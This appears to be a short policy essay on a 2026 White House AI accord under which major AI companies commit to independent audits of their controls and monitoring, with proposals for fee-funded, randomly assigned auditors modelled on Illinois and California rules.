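**The White House accord** is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Each company promises to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls and monitoring work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, according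 to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A board committee can help when employees are hiding something from their directors, as allegedly happened at Super Micro, but it is much less useful if the directors approve of the concealment. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the biggest compute providers, haven't signed the accord, and Google's promise concerns its models more than its cloud customers. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops, and lawmakers could add the missing rules then.

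Latham & Watkins reports that Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law. A similar fee on developers and suppliers could go into a central fund that pays auditors. The regulator could draw auditors at random from a register like California's and have a second firm re-check at least a fifth of their work. The same auditor should examine the developer and its suppliers, have a legal right to both sets of original records, and send the full report to the regulator.

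Random assignment will be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both the independence and the technical knowledge that Illinois requires. If there are only three or four candidates, a developer could build relationships with all of them. Developers can also fairly object to showing a stranger their most valuable secrets. They could be allowed to reject an auditor who works for a rival or has poor security, as long as they give the regulator a reason and the regulator draws the replacement.
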